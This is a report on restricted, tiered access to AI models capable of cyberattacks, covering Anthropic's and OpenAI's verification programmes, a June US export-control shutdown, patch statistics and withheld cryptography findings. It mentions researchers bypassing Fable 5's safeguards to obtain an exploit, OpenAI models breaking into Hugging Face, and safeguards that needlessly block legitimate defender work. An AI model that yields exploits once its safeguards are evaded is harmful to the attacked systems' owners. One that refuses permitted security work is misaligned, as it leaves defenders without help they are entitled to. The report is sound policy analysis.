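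Anthropic now restricts what customers may do with its models more than which models they may use. It tested how many of 1,829 published vulnerabilities its models could find again. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, Mythos 5.1 found 78.3%, and Opus 5.5, which is on general sale, found 81.3% with its safeguards switched off. Opus 5.5 was therefore slightly better at this task than Mythos 5.1, the restricted model from September, but Opus's safeguards block much of a professional tester's work.

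### What Anthropic checks

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers of access. Every applicant must provide a government photo ID and describe their security work, and organisations must also provide their registration details.

| Tier | What it permits | Who can apply | Further evidence | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | None | No default limit | Two days |
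| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Proof of testing work, such as a recent CVE credit or an accreditation | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access doesn't allow | Up to 25 | None |

Organisations must also confirm that they protect their accounts. Defense Access requires a second login factor and access keys that change at least every seven days, so a stolen key soon stops working. Red Team Access adds devices that the organisation controls and background checks. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each applicant for Specialized Access, but existing Glasswing partners moved into this tier without a new review for the models they already used.

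A security firm that wants to use the programme for clients needs separate approval for each service. Its clients may receive finished reports or use a simple product built on the model, but they can't give the model instructions themselves.

Anthropic tested the tiers by having Opus 5.5 attempt ten simulated cyber operations five times each. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives the results. Without approval, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and 34 (68%) succeeded, practically the same as the 67.6% that Anthropic reports for Opus 5.5 without safeguards. On this test, the tiers clearly separate attackers' work from other work. Anthropic warns that Defense Access still blocks some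 work it is supposed to allow, and most defenders would also want to know how often.

### OpenAI's separate models for security work

OpenAI adopted tiers earlier. In May, the public could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, while users who passed identity checks could do more with it through Trusted Access for Cyber. A smaller group could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, which had the fewest restrictions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tunes GPT-5.5-Cyber for more permissive security workflows* (2026) explains that OpenAI trained this variant mainly to refuse fewer requests and didn't intend it to be much more capable.

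The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers* compares the responses at three levels of access to a request for a working exploit for a known vulnerability. The public model refused. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access wrote and documented the code. GPT-5.5-Cyber also ran the attack and took over a test server. Even at this level, OpenAI blocks requests to steal passwords or attack other people's systems. From June, individuals at the highest level needed a phishing-resistant login method.

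OpenAI then brought its security models into a wider programme called Daybreak. It added GPT-5.6-Cyber and two tiers of access weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general models, while Daybreak Red gives them the models trained for security work. Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* reports that OpenAI checks users' identities and account security, monitors what they do, limits them to approved uses and requires legal attestations.

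The two tiers differ greatly in how often they complete risky requests, such as those for chains of exploits or ways to bypass a login. In OpenAI's internal test, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of these requests. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% with its standard safeguards and 2% through Daybreak Blue. Approval for Blue made almost no difference to this kind of work, so a penetration tester would need Red. For its next generation, OpenAI again trained a separate security model, GPT-6 Cyber, alongside the general GPT-6 Astra.

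### The June export-control order

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that Anthropic may have had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

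*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, provide an exploit. Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same, and more than 100 security leaders agreed in an open letter. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security argued that such information was far more valuable to defenders than to attackers, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*.

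If they are right, the order took little away from attackers. But it took Mythos 5 away from defenders, even though it was Fable 5 that the Amazon researchers had bypassed, and approved Mythos users were allowed to look for vulnerabilities anyway. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company's other models remained available, so Glasswing partners could presumably go back to Mythos Preview.

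The government still had some reason to worry, because another company had partly defeated safeguards that Anthropic had just declared good enough. A White House official told Politico that the order was "a last resort" after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate.

About 100 US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 in late June, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The department lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved US organisations at first. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. It also added a classifier that it says blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, but the classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests.

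The Atlantic Council's article argues that export controls were the wrong tool, because they normally target a specific use, such as building a weapon. It also criticises the government for negotiating the terms privately, which left other developers unsure what would get their own models suspended.

### A voluntary review that OpenAI waited for

OpenAI soon faced a similar restriction, limiting the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lee (2026) reports in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that by 29 June the model was waiting for official approval.

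No law required this. An executive order of 2 June had asked officials to design, by 1 August, a framework for developers to voluntarily share their strongest models with the government before release. But a developer that had just seen a competitor lose two products overnight would probably hesitate to refuse.

In October, the government still had not published the framework. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, asks which models the framework covers, who can read it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does stop them, Britain's AI Security Institute could lose early access to the models it tests.

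### What defenders did with the head start

Glasswing's first partners had Mythos Preview for about nine weeks before the public could buy a model of the same class, and for longer before attackers could get one without safeguards. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027, and warned that some might release them without protection against misuse.

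This lead time helps only if defenders use it to repair software. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports more than 9,300 patches for the roughly 135,000 vulnerabilities that the partners and Anthropic had found by October. That is about 7% if each patch fixed one flaw, but the true share could be higher because one patch can fix several. The partners' figures also come from only 33 organisations. Still, Anthropic (2026) wrote on 8 October that the project had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

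The other main argument for restricted access is accountability. Anthropic knows who its approved users are, can usually examine their requests and can withdraw their access. A criminal who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no record of requests for a laboratory to examine. But the laboratories can only hold an account's owner responsible, and criminals already sell accounts stolen from companies. An account with Red Team Access would be worth much more to them than an ordinary one, so the strict rules about keys and devices make sense.

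### Who was left out

Anthropic first gave Mythos to large organisations because flaws in their software affect the most people. It expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools, but only about 200 organisations had Mythos in June. Chris Boehm of the security firm Zero Networks told Help Net Security that a capability at that scale "barely moves the needle for the industry".

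Restricted access also affects competition. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. A security firm with access can sell better searches for software flaws than rivals without it. The laboratory that decides who gets access also earns money from the firms it approves.

The October changes addressed much of this criticism. Independent researchers and volunteer maintainers can now apply for Defense Access with an ordinary paid plan. Anthropic has also promised up to $15 million to help state, local, tribal and territorial governments in the US, according to StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program*.

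Some defenders still can't get the access they need. A freelance researcher can't get Red Team Access, even to write an exploit that proves a flaw to a sceptical maintainer. A small testing firm without a CVE credit or similar proof must have been in business for a year, employ two certified testers and show evidence of recent work. An established firm could probably meet these requirements, but the one-year rule excludes new firms.

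An applicant's location can also affect whether it gets access. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police. These rules reduce the risk of misuse, but they could exclude a hospital because of the country it is in.

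### Who knows about unpatched flaws

If each of the 9,300 patches fixed one flaw, about 125,000 known flaws were still open in October. Each partner mainly knows about flaws in its own products, so no single organisation necessarily has the whole list. But the Cyber Verification Program requires most users to let Anthropic store their data so that it can monitor for misuse, and those records presumably include details of unpatched flaws at many companies. Anthropic also knows of thousands of confirmed flaws in open-source software that it has not yet reported to the maintainers.

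OpenAI has a similar collection. It says GPT-5.6-Cyber found more than 400 vulnerabilities in one operating system's kernel that could give an attacker greater control of a machine. OpenAI is working with partners to disclose and fix them. Anyone who stole such records could start writing exploits without searching for flaws. Anthropic plans to let eligible customers keep their data in cloud systems they control. This would spread the risk but would not protect the laboratories' own findings.

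Both laboratories also withheld findings about cryptography. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and kept their methods secret. According to the statement, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers, which both companies plan to adopt in the first half of 2027. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery was new and valid. Secrecy is easier to justify here than for an ordinary software flaw, because replacing an algorithm means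 changing every program and device that relies on it. But secrecy also leaves companies not knowing which of their systems to change first.

### When safeguards block defenders

Defenders and attackers often ask a model for the same things. After a break-in, for example, an engineer may paste an intruder's program into a chat and ask how it avoids detection. The intruder might ask the same question to improve the program, and a classifier can't easily distinguish the engineer from the intruder.

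Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on the company's public models "block most cyber work". The safeguards still allow everyday tasks such as reviewing code and looking for flaws in one's own source code. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic's Dianne Penn told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work might go to a weaker model.

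In early testing, Fable 5.2 had about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says it is just as well protected. If both claims are true and the two models received similar requests, more than half of Fable 5.1's cybersecurity blocks were unnecessary.

Hugging Face says it needed an open-weight model while responding to the July break-in because the safeguards on commercial models got in the way. Approval might have solved this problem, but even Anthropic's current target of two days is a long wait with an intruder in the network. Companies that expect to need these models in an emergency should apply beforehand or keep an open-weight model ready.

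Attackers can use open-weight models too. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, the numbers that make it work. By August, Kimi K3 had completed the British institute's simulated network attack once, but the best closed models were still clearly ahead, so restricting them makes attacks harder for now. As open-weight models catch up, the restrictions will hinder attackers less, while defenders who rely on commercial models will still face refusals and have to apply for access.
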